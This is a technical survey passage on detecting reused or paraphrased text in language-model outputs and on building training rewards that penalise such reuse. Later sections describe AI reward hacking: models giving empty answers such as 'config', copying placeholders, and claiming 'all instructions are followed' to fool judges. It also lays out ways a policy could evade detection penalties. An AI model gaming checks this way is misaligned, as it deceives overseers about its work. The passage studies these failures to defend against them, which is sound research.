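The winning team, JLP, ran a separate search for each sentence of an article. It searched a BM25 index of whole papers and an embedding index of paragraphs, then combined the two ranked lists. A paper gets 1/(k + rank) points from each list, where k is a constant, and the program adds up the points over all sentences. A paper can therefore score higher by matching many sentences weakly than by matching one strongly. With k = 60, a common choice, a paper that ranks first for one sentence and never appears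 again gets 0.016 points, while one that ranks twentieth for ten sentences gets 0.125.

JLP built 200 practice articles from the corpus to tune its system, and found that single sentences worked better than any longer stretch of text. This is probably because most sentences in a merged article each come from a single source, while a paragraph or a whole article mixes several.

Most systems often found the last-merged source but missed the two earlier ones, which gives the score of 0.73 calculated above. JLP's results did not cluster at that score. So traces of the earlier papers had often survived two rounds of rewriting, but whole-article searches were not sensitive enough to detect them.

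#### Articles written in one step

Greiner-Petter and colleagues made the second set, 543 articles not filtered for traces of their sources, because a real plagiarist would not check that such traces remained. GPT-OSS wrote each article from the full text of three papers, supplied in a single prompt. The prompt asked for a "new, original research paper" and gave target lengths, but did not forbid inventing results. After publishing the first results, the organizers found invalid queries in this set and issued the corrected scores shown in the table.

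Number matching fell from 0.184 in the main set to 0.065 with the one-shot prompt. The main set's prompt forbade invented numerical results and its graders rewarded distinctive details, while the one-shot prompt did neither. Figures therefore help identify the source only if something in the task makes the model keep them.

The other results are harder to interpret. BM25 scored lower than on the main set, but several teams scored higher. The two sets used different grades and different mixes of writers, so their scores are not directly comparable. The one-shot set also had more articles for which every system scored poorly. The model could ignore a source or make up content, and Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not guarantee that all the sources were still traceable. They questioned whether some of these articles contained enough source material to count as plagiarism, so they did not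 use the set for the main ranking.

Even the filtered set had one such case. DeepSeek-R1 was given sources that included papers on turning stories into video and on image recognition, and it wrote an article about digital health tools. No system found any of the sources, and the organizers concluded after reading the article that the model had made it all up. A failed search therefore doesn't show that a model evaded detection by disguising its source, because the model may not have used the source at all.

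### Why simple word matching worked

In PAN's 2025 test, a word-overlap program found only 5% of the plagiarism. BM25's strong result a year later is consistent with this, because the two programs did different jobs. The first needed runs of overlapping n-grams and had to locate individual passages. BM25 needs only single words, and it can add up weak evidence from an article of several thousand words.

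Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of physics and computer science, the fields that supplied most of the sources. Many technical terms survive heavy paraphrasing because replacing them would change the meaning. A long article contains enough of these terms to identify a paper, especially after a filter has selected for them. The earlier sentence about charging drivers at rush hour contains no such terms, and BM25 would give its paraphrase a score of 0.

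Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Representational Similarity* how much text length matters. They turned the 2025 data into 6,791 pairs of whole papers and asked only whether one paper reused the other. A check for shared runs of characters, in the style of the 2012 competition, found 96% of the pairs with reuse but also wrongly flagged 39% of the pairs without it.

The gap between BM25 and embeddings in the 2026 baselines says little about embeddings in general. A single vector for a whole article blurs the contributions of its sources. Guo and colleagues repeated the search on the 200 filtered articles with smaller pieces of text:

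| Search | Whole article | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.496 | 0.505 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.448 | 0.624 |
| Linq embeddings, with the sources also split | not reported | 0.743 |

The scores are nDCG@10 and are not directly comparable with the organizers' scores, since Guo and colleagues searched 86,822 papers and got a lower result for BM25. Splitting the article barely improved BM25's top ten, though it raised the share of sources found in the top 100 from 74% to 86%. The embeddings improved much more. BM25 did better than embeddings of whole articles but worse than embeddings of sentences.

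### Reuse or just the same topic?

A penalty requires detecting whether the output reuses the source at all, and BM25 is much worse at this than at ranking the true source above other papers, which is all a search requires. On the 2025 pairs, BM25 found 95% of the reuse with a precision of 75%, but flagging every pair would have given a precision of 70%, because 70% of the pairs contained reuse. BM25 wrongly flagged 76% of the pairs without reuse, and Linq flagged 66%.

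Guo and colleagues also tested pairs of news articles about the same event, treating every pair as free of reuse. BM25 flagged 71% of the pairs. Some of these flags may have been correct, because articles about the same event can share text. Still, a penalty with this many false alarms would push a model off the topic, as an embedding penalty can.

Their alternative measures how much a source helps a language model predict the output:

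D = log p(output | source) − log p(output)

For example, a model might give the word "niobium" a probability of 0.001 without the source and 0.1 with it. The word then adds log(100), or about 4.6, to D. An ordinary word that the model could predict without the source adds almost nothing. Rare terms thus count for more here too, but only if this source makes them easier to predict.

To check that D responds to reuse, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of each source with unrelated news text. Copied passages scored higher the more reused material they left in, while newly written passages scored near zero throughout. With the best of three models, the average of D per word piece found 97% of the reuse in the 2025 pairs and wrongly flagged about 20% of the other pairs. Using the measure to reorder the 1,000 best candidates in the 2026 task raised nDCG@10 from 0.768 to 0.832.

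Topic remained a problem for the simple average, which flagged 63% of the same-event news pairs. A classifier based on how the gains were distributed over the text flagged only 2 in 1,600 (0.125%). It was trained on 6,400 similar news pairs, so it may do worse on other kinds of text. The method also needs two passes through a language model for every pair, which takes a lot of compute for a large collection but is manageable when the only source is the one in the prompt.

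### Searching a store of earlier outputs

The same kind of search can recognize a model's text after someone has paraphrased it. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a company offering a language model store everything the model writes. To check a suspicious text, the company searches the store for the closest match and flags the text if the match is close enough. This works for any writing style because the program looks for a particular earlier text rather than general signs of machine writing.

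BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, so after BM25 had found the best match, Krishna and colleagues scored its word overlap with the suspicious text using F1, which runs from 0 to 1. They set the threshold to flag 1% of human answers to the same questions.

They tested the defence on answers of about 300 tokens from three language models. A separate model paraphrased the answers, strongly changing their wording and order. With 3,000 stored answers, BM25 recognized between 96.2% and 97.8% of the paraphrases, and an embedding search recognized between 85.1% and 87.7%. When the store also held the other two models' answers to the same questions, BM25 still recognized at least 94.4%.

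Here BM25 separated paraphrases from human texts on the same questions, which seems to conflict with its 71% error rate on news. The threshold probably explains part of the difference, because Krishna and colleagues chose theirs using innocent texts that answered the same questions. The kind of text also matters, because two people explaining something may choose different examples, while two reports of one event have to give the same names and figures. A developer should therefore set the threshold using innocent texts that share both the topic and the necessary facts.

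The defence also remained effective with larger stores. As a store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, BM25's detection rate fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for texts based on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for those based on Wikipedia. Text length made a bigger difference. BM25 detected fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 words to search with, and its performance levelled off at about 50 words.

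Krishna and colleagues note that a company can recognize only its own models' output, and that text from open models people run on their own computers is not stored. Storing conversations also raises privacy concerns, since a search service might reveal something about them. The researchers suggest restricting the service to trusted users and returning only a yes or no.

A later paper, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), found that the search worked well after one paraphrase but that its accuracy could fall to about 50% after five. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that it is unclear whether repeatedly paraphrased texts keep their original meaning. If they don't, the detection rate fell partly because content was lost, as may also have happened with PAN's one-shot set.

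### Using traces in a penalty

The main argument for penalizing traces is that a model often has to give up content to remove them. Whether this protects the penalty depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to an answer that states the resonator's material, temperature and coherence time, and 0 to any other answer. The penalty is λ times the BM25 score, divided by the score of an exact copy so that it runs from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the earlier sentences earn the following rewards:

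| Output | Task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Paraphrase with abbreviated units | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Vague sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paraphrase with abbreviated units scores highest, so some traces can be removed without losing content. A model is quite likely to write "mK" even without training. If the developer normalizes abbreviations and units too, the ordinary paraphrase scores highest. The content argument then holds, but the penalty still hasn't stopped the reuse. Raising λ above about 1.3 makes the vague sentence score highest. If the grader doesn't check the facts and gives the vague sentence 1 point too, that sentence scores highest at any λ.

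A trace penalty therefore suits tasks where a good answer doesn't need the source's details, such as writing a new exam question or story. It is a poor fit for summaries and answers about a document, where readers want those details and the penalty mostly discourages accuracy.

The evidence for such a penalty also comes entirely from fixed texts. PAN's organizers imagined a plagiarist trying to avoid detection, but their prompts only told the models to paraphrase or write something new. No entrant faced a writer trained against BM25. Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text once and did not try again if it was detected. They acknowledge that someone with access to the detector could keep changing a text until it passed, and suggest limiting the number of searches and watching for repeated attempts. Neither precaution can help in training, because the reward function has to score every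 attempt.

A model might learn to evade a BM25 penalty more easily than a check with a simple threshold. The BM25 score is a sum over words, so replacing even one rare term lowers the penalty, and training can reinforce each replacement separately. D may be harder to lower this way because it depends on the context of every word, but Guo and colleagues did not train a model against it.

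## Translation and mixed languages

Translation keeps nearly all of a text's content while changing nearly every word. In French, the earlier sentence about charging drivers at rush hour might read, "Les villes devraient faire payer davantage les automobilistes aux heures de pointe, car l'espace routier est alors le plus rare." The two sentences share no words, so every word-overlap score is 0.

Translation sometimes leaves numbers and technical terms unchanged. In German, the sentence about the niobium resonator might read, "Wir kühlten den Resonator aus Niob auf 20 Millikelvin und maßen eine Kohärenzzeit von 34 Mikrosekunden." With the weights used earlier, BM25 gives this 11.5 points for "Resonator", "Millikelvin" and "34", about 40% of the score of an exact copy. Russian uses a different alphabet, so a Russian translation would match only the numbers and score 1.4.

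A model rarely answers an English prompt in French, so a translation starts with a low probability. Suppose that probability is 0.001 in the earlier example, the checks block every verbatim copy and English paraphrase, and the grader gives a translation full reward. The best policy then translates with probability 0.03 at β = 0.5 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

### Translating before comparing

The most direct method is to translate the output into the source's language and then apply an ordinary check. This requires a translation system for every language the policy might use, and a translation of every output during training.

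Translating the text back into English rarely restores the original wording. The French sentence might come back as "Cities should make motorists pay more at peak times, because road space is then scarcest." Seven of its words also appear in the source, but no three-word sequence does, so a trigram check still scores it 0. The result is a paraphrase of the source, so the second check must be able to detect paraphrases. If the policy also paraphrased while translating, even fewer words would match.

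Precise translation matters less when the aim is only to find candidate sources. *Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection: A Case Study of European Universities Academic Works* describes a system that chains translation tools to cover 100 languages during its search. The system then uses multilingual embeddings to compare sentences from the suspicious document with those from the candidates.

### Dictionaries and shared concepts

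*Cross-Language Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2010) compares three methods that don't require a full translation. The simplest removes accents, counts three-character sequences, and compares the counts by cosine similarity. It needs no training, but it depends on a shared alphabet and related spellings, such as "temperature" and "température".

The second method uses a statistical dictionary, which lists the probability that one word translates another. A program learns these probabilities from texts with matched translations. The method adds up the probabilities for all pairs of words in the two texts, subtracts 0.1 for each word without a possible translation, and multiplies the result by

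exp(−½ · [(r − μ)/σ]²)

Here r is the length of the second text divided by the length of the first, μ is the average ratio for translations between those languages, and σ is its standard deviation. For English and French, μ is 1.093 and σ is 0.157. A French text 1.5 times as long as the English one gets a factor of 0.035, so a policy could evade this check by padding its translation. For English and Polish, σ is 6.399 and the same ratio gets a factor of 0.999, so the length test has almost no effect.

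The third method describes each text by its similarity to a fixed set of Wikipedia articles that exist in both languages. Suppose the English sentence has similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the English articles on traffic, taxes and museums, and the French sentence has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 to their French counterparts. The cosine between these two lists is 0.97, computed without translating either sentence. A French article arguing against road charges could get a similar list, so this method has the same problem with shared topics as embeddings.

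Potthast and colleagues tested the methods on 10,000 European Union legal documents and 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each of six languages. The legal documents were translations of each other, but the Wikipedia articles only covered the same subjects. For each of 1,000 English queries, the team ranked the documents in the other language by similarity to the query, then by similarity to the query's counterpart in that language, and measured how well the top 100 agreed. A score of 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

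| English with | Legal: dictionary | Legal: concepts | Legal: characters | Wikipedia: dictionary | Wikipedia: concepts | Wikipedia: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| French | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

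The dictionary method did best on exact translations in three of the five language pairs. In a separate test, it was nearly perfect at finding the translation of a legal document, except in Polish. It did poorly on Wikipedia articles, which were not translations of each other, and this suggests that it would also struggle with reworded translations. The concept method did better on Polish, but Potthast and colleagues attributed much of the variation between languages to the software that prepared each language's text.

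For a penalty, a high score on the Wikipedia test is not clearly good, because it may reflect only a shared topic.

Later methods use larger stores of concepts. *A Simple and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (2023) combines multilingual thesauri with a multilingual language model and tests this on English paired with Russian, French and Spanish. *Detecting Cross-Language Plagiarism using Open Knowledge Graphs* (2021) compares concepts from a database of linked facts. It splits documents into fragments that overlap by three sentences, which helps detect copied passages that cross a fragment boundary.

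Short passages are hard for all these methods, as they were for BM25 within one language, because they contain few words or concepts to match.

### Multilingual embeddings

A multilingual embedding model gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so the check can compare them directly. The model needs training data in both languages, and the check needs a threshold that suits both the language pair and the topic.

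*Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) tested whether multilingual embedding models can distinguish a translation from similar sentences with different meanings. For each French or German sentence, the models had to rank the correct translation above four distractors written by a language model. Multilingual-e5-large, one of five models tested, averaged about 91% accuracy, compared with 20% for chance.

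French and German are closely related to English and have plenty of training data, so this result may not carry over to more distant languages. Ranking the right sentence first is also easier than deciding whether any copying took place, as the BM25 results showed.

In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) looked for sentences that news agencies had reused across languages, without translating the articles in full. They used publication times to identify the likely source. They found reuse in 52% of one group of articles and 1.6% of another. Most of it was paraphrase or a combination of several sources rather than literal translation. In English articles it tended to come in the middle or at the end, so a check that compared only the opening paragraphs would miss much of it.

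Simple methods still do badly on distant languages. *Translating or Stealing?* (2026) tested string matching, a basic classifier and an old type of word embedding on an Arabic translation of an English short story, and their accuracy was between 23% and 26%. About 60% of the text was direct translation, 30% paraphrase and 10% original, so labelling everything as direct translation would have been about 60% accurate. The test used only one story and simple methods, so it is weak evidence about current embedding models.

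### Tests of plagiarism tools

Commercial tools were slow to adopt cross-language checks. Foltýnek and colleagues (2020) tested 15 plagiarism tools on documents in eight languages. The documents included an English Wikipedia article translated into each of the other languages, half by Google and half by hand, and translations between Czech and Slovak and from Russian into Latvian. Reviewers gave each tool 0 points if it found one sentence or less of the copied text, and 5 if it found all or almost all of it.

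The 15 tools scored an average of 2.4 for direct copying, 1.9 for synonym replacement, 1.1 for paraphrase and 0.3 for translation. Only Akademia, which let users select a language to check for translations, scored above 0.5 on translation. It got 1.1, compared with 2.1 for direct copying.

Even these low scores overstate how well the tools recognized translation. Most matches were in the reference lists, which look much the same in any language, and some Slovak passages matched their Czech translations because the two languages share words. *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022) found a similar problem in tests with English, French and Arabic. No tool found a source in its original language, and when one flagged translated text, it had found another translation already on the web.

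The tools may have improved since then. In 2025, *How StrikePlagiarism.com reveals translated plagiarism*, an article in Times Higher Education, said that the company's software, which scored 0.4 in the 2020 test, detects translations in more than 100 languages. The article was sponsored, so it is weak evidence of how often the software succeeds.

### Disguised test questions

Developers face a related problem when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. They usually remove these questions by searching the training data for strings that also appear in the test, which misses rephrased and translated copies. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of check on the same set of such copies.

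A model can still learn a test's answers from rephrased or translated questions. Llama 2 13B, an open model, scored 54.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 85.9% after training on rephrased versions of the test's questions and answer options, and 80.9% after training on Chinese translations instead.

For each of three subjects, Yang and colleagues then made 100 pairs that each matched an original question with its disguised version, plus 100 random pairs. The n-gram check searched for shared runs of ten words, and the embedding checks used a cosine threshold of 0.5. For the last check, the researchers asked a strong language model, such as GPT-4, whether two questions were the same. The table gives F1 scores, where random guessing scores 0.5.

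| Check | Algebra: English | Algebra: Chinese | Sociology: English | Sociology: Chinese | US history: English | US history: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-QA embeddings | 0.985 | 0.179 | 0.985 | 0.020 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Language model | 0.960 | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

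The Multi-QA embeddings worked well on English paraphrases but failed on Chinese translations. The multilingual embeddings worked on the translations but scored 0.111 on English history questions, which means they found at most 12 of the 100 paraphrases. It is not clear why they did so much better on the Chinese versions.

The same thing happened with code. For a program translated from Python to C, the n-gram check scored 0, the two embedding models scored 0.438 and 0.774, and the language model scored 0.974. A ban on copying code therefore also has to cover translation between programming languages.

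The n-gram check scored 0 partly because of how the disguised questions were made. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question, ran a check such as n-gram overlap, and tried again if the check still found a match. They also changed the format of large numbers and switched between abbreviations and full terms. This process resembles training on a small scale, because it keeps only the texts that pass. The questions were not selected to pass the language-model check in this way, so its high scores show that it can detect ordinary disguises, but not that it would work against a policy trained to evade it.

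For a large collection, the language-model check first used embeddings to select the most similar items. If the embeddings didn't cover a translation's language, the translation might never reach the language model.

### Mixed languages during training

A developer can block full translation more easily by requiring the output to be in the prompt's language. This rule doesn't stop a model from paraphrasing, and it doesn't help when the task calls for another language, such as writing a French article from English sources. It also requires a reliable check of the output's language, which developers already need for another reason.

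Reinforcement learning can make a model mix languages even when the reward contains no copying penalty. In Mistral's early runs for *Magistral*, the model produced answers that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. These answers were coherent, but users would not want them. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, and Mistral had removed the KL penalty, so nothing in the reward discouraged the model from drifting into other languages.

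Besides giving the 0.1 bonus for consistent language, Mistral translated 10% of the English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and instructed the model in the prompt to reason and answer in the user's language. The model then followed the user's language with little mixing, and could also reason in languages outside the translated set. These observations came partly from conversations with the model, and Mistral did not publish mixing rates with and without the bonus.

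The loss in accuracy is also uncertain. The table shows the percentage of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, that the trained model solved on the first attempt, averaged over repeated runs.

| English | Spanish | French | German | Italian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.6 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 63.7 |

Scores in the other languages were 4.3 to 9.9 percentage points lower than in English. The gap was about the same before training, although Mistral suggests that restricting the language of reasoning may have caused it. Only a run without the bonus could separate its effect on scores from the model's existing weakness in those languages.

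The bonus also depends on the language of the problem, so a model can't earn it by answering every question in English. But the classifier assigns a single language to the whole of the reasoning or the answer, so it may miss a few foreign words. It also skips formulas and code blocks, so a model could put text in another language there without losing the bonus.

Non-English tokens also appeared in some stories from an experiment in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a fixed list of criteria and a language model that scored each story. In the published example, a non-English token appears where a reader would expect the number of years a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

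The paper calls this reward hacking. The reward kept rising after the stories' win rate against the original model stopped improving, so the judge's scores had become a poor measure of quality. But the paper does not report how often the foreign tokens appeared or show that they raised a story's score. They may have had no effect on the score, in which case training would not have discouraged them.

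A language classifier applied to the whole story would probably miss a single foreign word too, since one word in a thousand hardly changes the overall language. Counting characters from unexpected alphabets would catch a Chinese or Russian word in an English story, but not a French one. Catching the French word would require checking individual words, with exceptions for names, quotations and borrowed terms.

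## Passing the rule without doing the task

A one-word answer contains no three-word runs, so it passes any check for them, however little information it gives. The clearest evidence that training can favour such empty answers comes from rewards made up entirely of checks.

### Rewards built from programmatic constraints

Developers often train models to follow instructions that a short program can verify. Each prompt combines a request, such as "explain what this function does", with one or more constraints on the wording, length or format of the answer. The model might have to include a keyword, stay under 100 words or write exactly three bullet points. The reward is the share of constraints that the answer meets:

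r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here n is the number of constraints, and each v is 1 if the answer meets that constraint and 0 if not. The request itself has no effect on the reward. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a widely used benchmark of this kind, and acknowledges that many real-world constraints have no easily verifiable answer.

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets. The instruction shows the format as `<<title>>`, and the checking program might only look for a matching pair of brackets. A model can then pass by copying the placeholder instead of writing a title.

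Short answers are also more likely to satisfy a constraint that forbids something, because they have fewer chances to break it. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a banned word, a 20-sentence answer passes 36% of the time and a one-sentence answer passes 95%.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. One prompt asked what a Python function does and required that no word appear more than five times. The starting model explained the function in three sentences and passed. After training on the checks, it answered "config", which also passed.

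Larger models sometimes do the same. Given one request by itself, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but scored 2.00. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

### The effect of training on checks alone

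Yoon and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without a reasoning stage, for a total of five settings. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization with a small KL penalty and about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but the average rating for how well the answers dealt with the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in the training, gave the ratings.

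Part of this drop might come from the constraints themselves, since some make a good answer harder to write. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, so those answers got worse with no gain in compliance. On prompts where the model passed only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points. Quality fell most on prompts with constraints on individual words, which were the hardest for the starting models. The answers to those prompts also became much shorter.

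### A likelihood bonus with a floor and a ceiling

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and an answer y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer. The first factor in the numerator is the probability that the answer meets the constraints, which the checks measure. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, without the constraints. "Config" scores high on the first factor and low on the second, but the reward includes only the first.

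The obvious repair is to reward the second factor too. The researchers measured it by the average log probability per token:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and π₀ is the starting model, which sees the request without the constraints. In one experiment, every answer that met at least one constraint earned an extra reward of 0.1 · exp(ℓ), and the model learned to repeat itself.

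Repetition increases the bonus because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict, so each repeated token has a log probability near 0 and raises the average. For example, 100 ordinary tokens with an average of −1.5 get a bonus of 0.022. If the model then repeats a phrase for 300 tokens with an average of −0.1, the overall average rises to −0.45 and the bonus to 0.064. In the experiment, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177.

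The researchers' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), therefore limits the likelihood that it rewards:

1. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The starting model computes ℓ for both answers, seeing only the request. The answer written with the constraints sets a floor, and the answer written without them sets a ceiling.
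3. During training, the checks score each new answer, and the unchanged starting model computes its ℓ.
4. An answer below the floor keeps its reward from the checks. An answer between the floor and the ceiling gets an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer above the ceiling gets nothing.

The ceiling is based on the assumption that an answer more predictable than the model's natural one is probably repetitive rather than better. If the floor is above the ceiling, no answer gets the bonus.

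Suppose the floor is −1.5 and the ceiling is −0.9, and three answers all meet the single constraint. "Config", with ℓ = −6, scores 1. A full explanation with ℓ = −1.2 scores 1.1, and a repetitive one with ℓ = −0.5 scores 0. Training then favours the full explanation. But a full explanation that breaks the constraint scores 0, which is less than "config" gets. The bonus can therefore only help once the model sometimes writes a full answer that meets the constraint.

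The table shows the results for the smallest model without its reasoning stage.

| Reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average ℓ | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the floor | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
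| CALIF without the ceiling | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Without the floor, the model went back to short, empty answers. Without the ceiling, its answers became longer and worse.

Across all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and kept quality at 4.59. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was 10.29 percentage points smaller than the 17.95-point gain from training on checks alone. Some of the lost compliance was probably of the "config" kind, which few users would miss.

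A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise because, with β = 0.05, the smallest model kept its original quality of 3.98 but its constraint satisfaction rose only to 23.00%. CALIF also outperformed the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks with broader criteria, while training on checks alone outperformed them in only 14.

CALIF protects against empty answers but not against reused content, because it relies on the starting model already answering the request well. That may not hold when the developer wants to stop copying. If the starting model would naturally copy the source, the likelihood of that answer sets the ceiling, and a close paraphrase could fall just below it and earn the bonus.

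### Judging intent and setting traps

Guo and colleagues added a language model as a judge. It decides whether an answer does what the user wanted, ignoring the surface constraints. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it passes both the judge and the other checks, so a copied placeholder earns 0.

Trap instructions are written to tempt a model into known shortcuts. A program searches each answer for patterns such as copied placeholders, dummy list entries and trivial repetition ("p p p"). The hack rate is the share of trap instructions for which the answer matches at least one pattern. This rate never affects the reward, so training doesn't directly teach the model to avoid detection.

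The intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. The rate peaked at 65.74% in a run that used only script-based checks. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the hacking. A judge with 7 billion parameters worked almost as well as one with 32 billion.

A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, a standard test of verifiable constraints, despite a high hack rate. The best model trained with the check scored 87.43%, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have chosen the worse model.

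In one case from training without the intent check, the model had to say which British Basketball League team was based in Plymouth and include at least two placeholders in square brackets. The passage in the prompt named the Plymouth Raiders, but the model replaced the team's name with a placeholder, writing that "[author]" was proud to have "[team]" play at "[place]".

The traps detect only patterns the researchers anticipated. A model could find a new kind of empty answer, especially one that also satisfies the judge, without raising the hack rate.

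### Answers that declare their own success

Judges can assess qualities such as tone that a simple program can't, but they are poor at counting. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different checks picked the answer that followed the instructions better from a pair. When the worse answer broke a rule on length, format or keywords, code was right 60.6% of the time and a reasoning model 31.5%. When it broke a rule on style or content, code was right 13.2% of the time and the reasoning model 48.1%. Scores can fall below 50%, presumably because a check that rates both answers equally has picked neither.

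Peng and colleagues therefore combined the two, using code for length, format and keywords and the judge for everything else. The reward rose faster during training when the judge alone verified every constraint, but the resulting model scored 81.7% on IFEval, compared with 84.5% for the combination. The researchers suggest the judge may have been easier to exploit.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick with a judge that answered a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each response. The reward was 1 if every answer was yes and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model added statements such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to give undeserved rewards. In one case, a teacher wanted number jokes for a kindergarten class. The model added a note after most of the jokes on the requirements they met, then revised the set and presented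 it again.

The researchers made two fixes. First, they trained the judge on human ratings, using about 5,000 prompts for imitation and 14,000 for reinforcement learning. Its F1 score against human labels rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as the 0.723 of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. F1 combines precision and recall, so it is not the percentage of judgments that were correct. Second, they added two questions to every rubric: whether the response was free of artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and whether its last sentence was complete.

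He and colleagues write that the added questions fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they support this with examples and give no hack rate. The trained model's score on their benchmark did rise, from 51.4% to 58.1%, with o3-mini as the judge instead of the training judge.

The improved judge still missed a wrong count in one example, where the prompt asked for a children's party invitation with only five exclamation marks. With the original judge, the trained model wrote an invitation and then kept rewriting it, claiming to correct the number of exclamation marks. With the improved judge, it wrote a single clean invitation, but used ten exclamation marks, an error that a line of code would have caught.

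### How judges hold up under training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how judges' decisions changed as models trained against them. Two small models solved school mathematics problems, and a judge rewarded them after seeing the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the smaller, half-billion-parameter model on 200 problems held back from training. Each pair of figures compares the start of training with step 150.

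| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

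Judges with a higher initial AUC tended to degrade less, but every judge in the table accepted more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Even the best judge, the largest Qwen model, went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%.

The small model did not clearly improve even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, so the judges were not the only obstacle. Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 5.4 percentage points, while none of the judges raised it by more than 4 points at any stage of training.

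The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent and complete. In one, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. So judges can miss errors in full-length answers as well as reward empty ones.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's weaknesses a model exploits first. Their judges had the correct answer for comparison, yet some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a solution. For each such pattern, the researchers calculated

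exposure = N · p · a

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the probability that the starting model writes the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern with p = 2% and a = 60% earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern with p = 0.3% and a = 90% earns about 0.7, so the model should exploit the first pattern sooner even though the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

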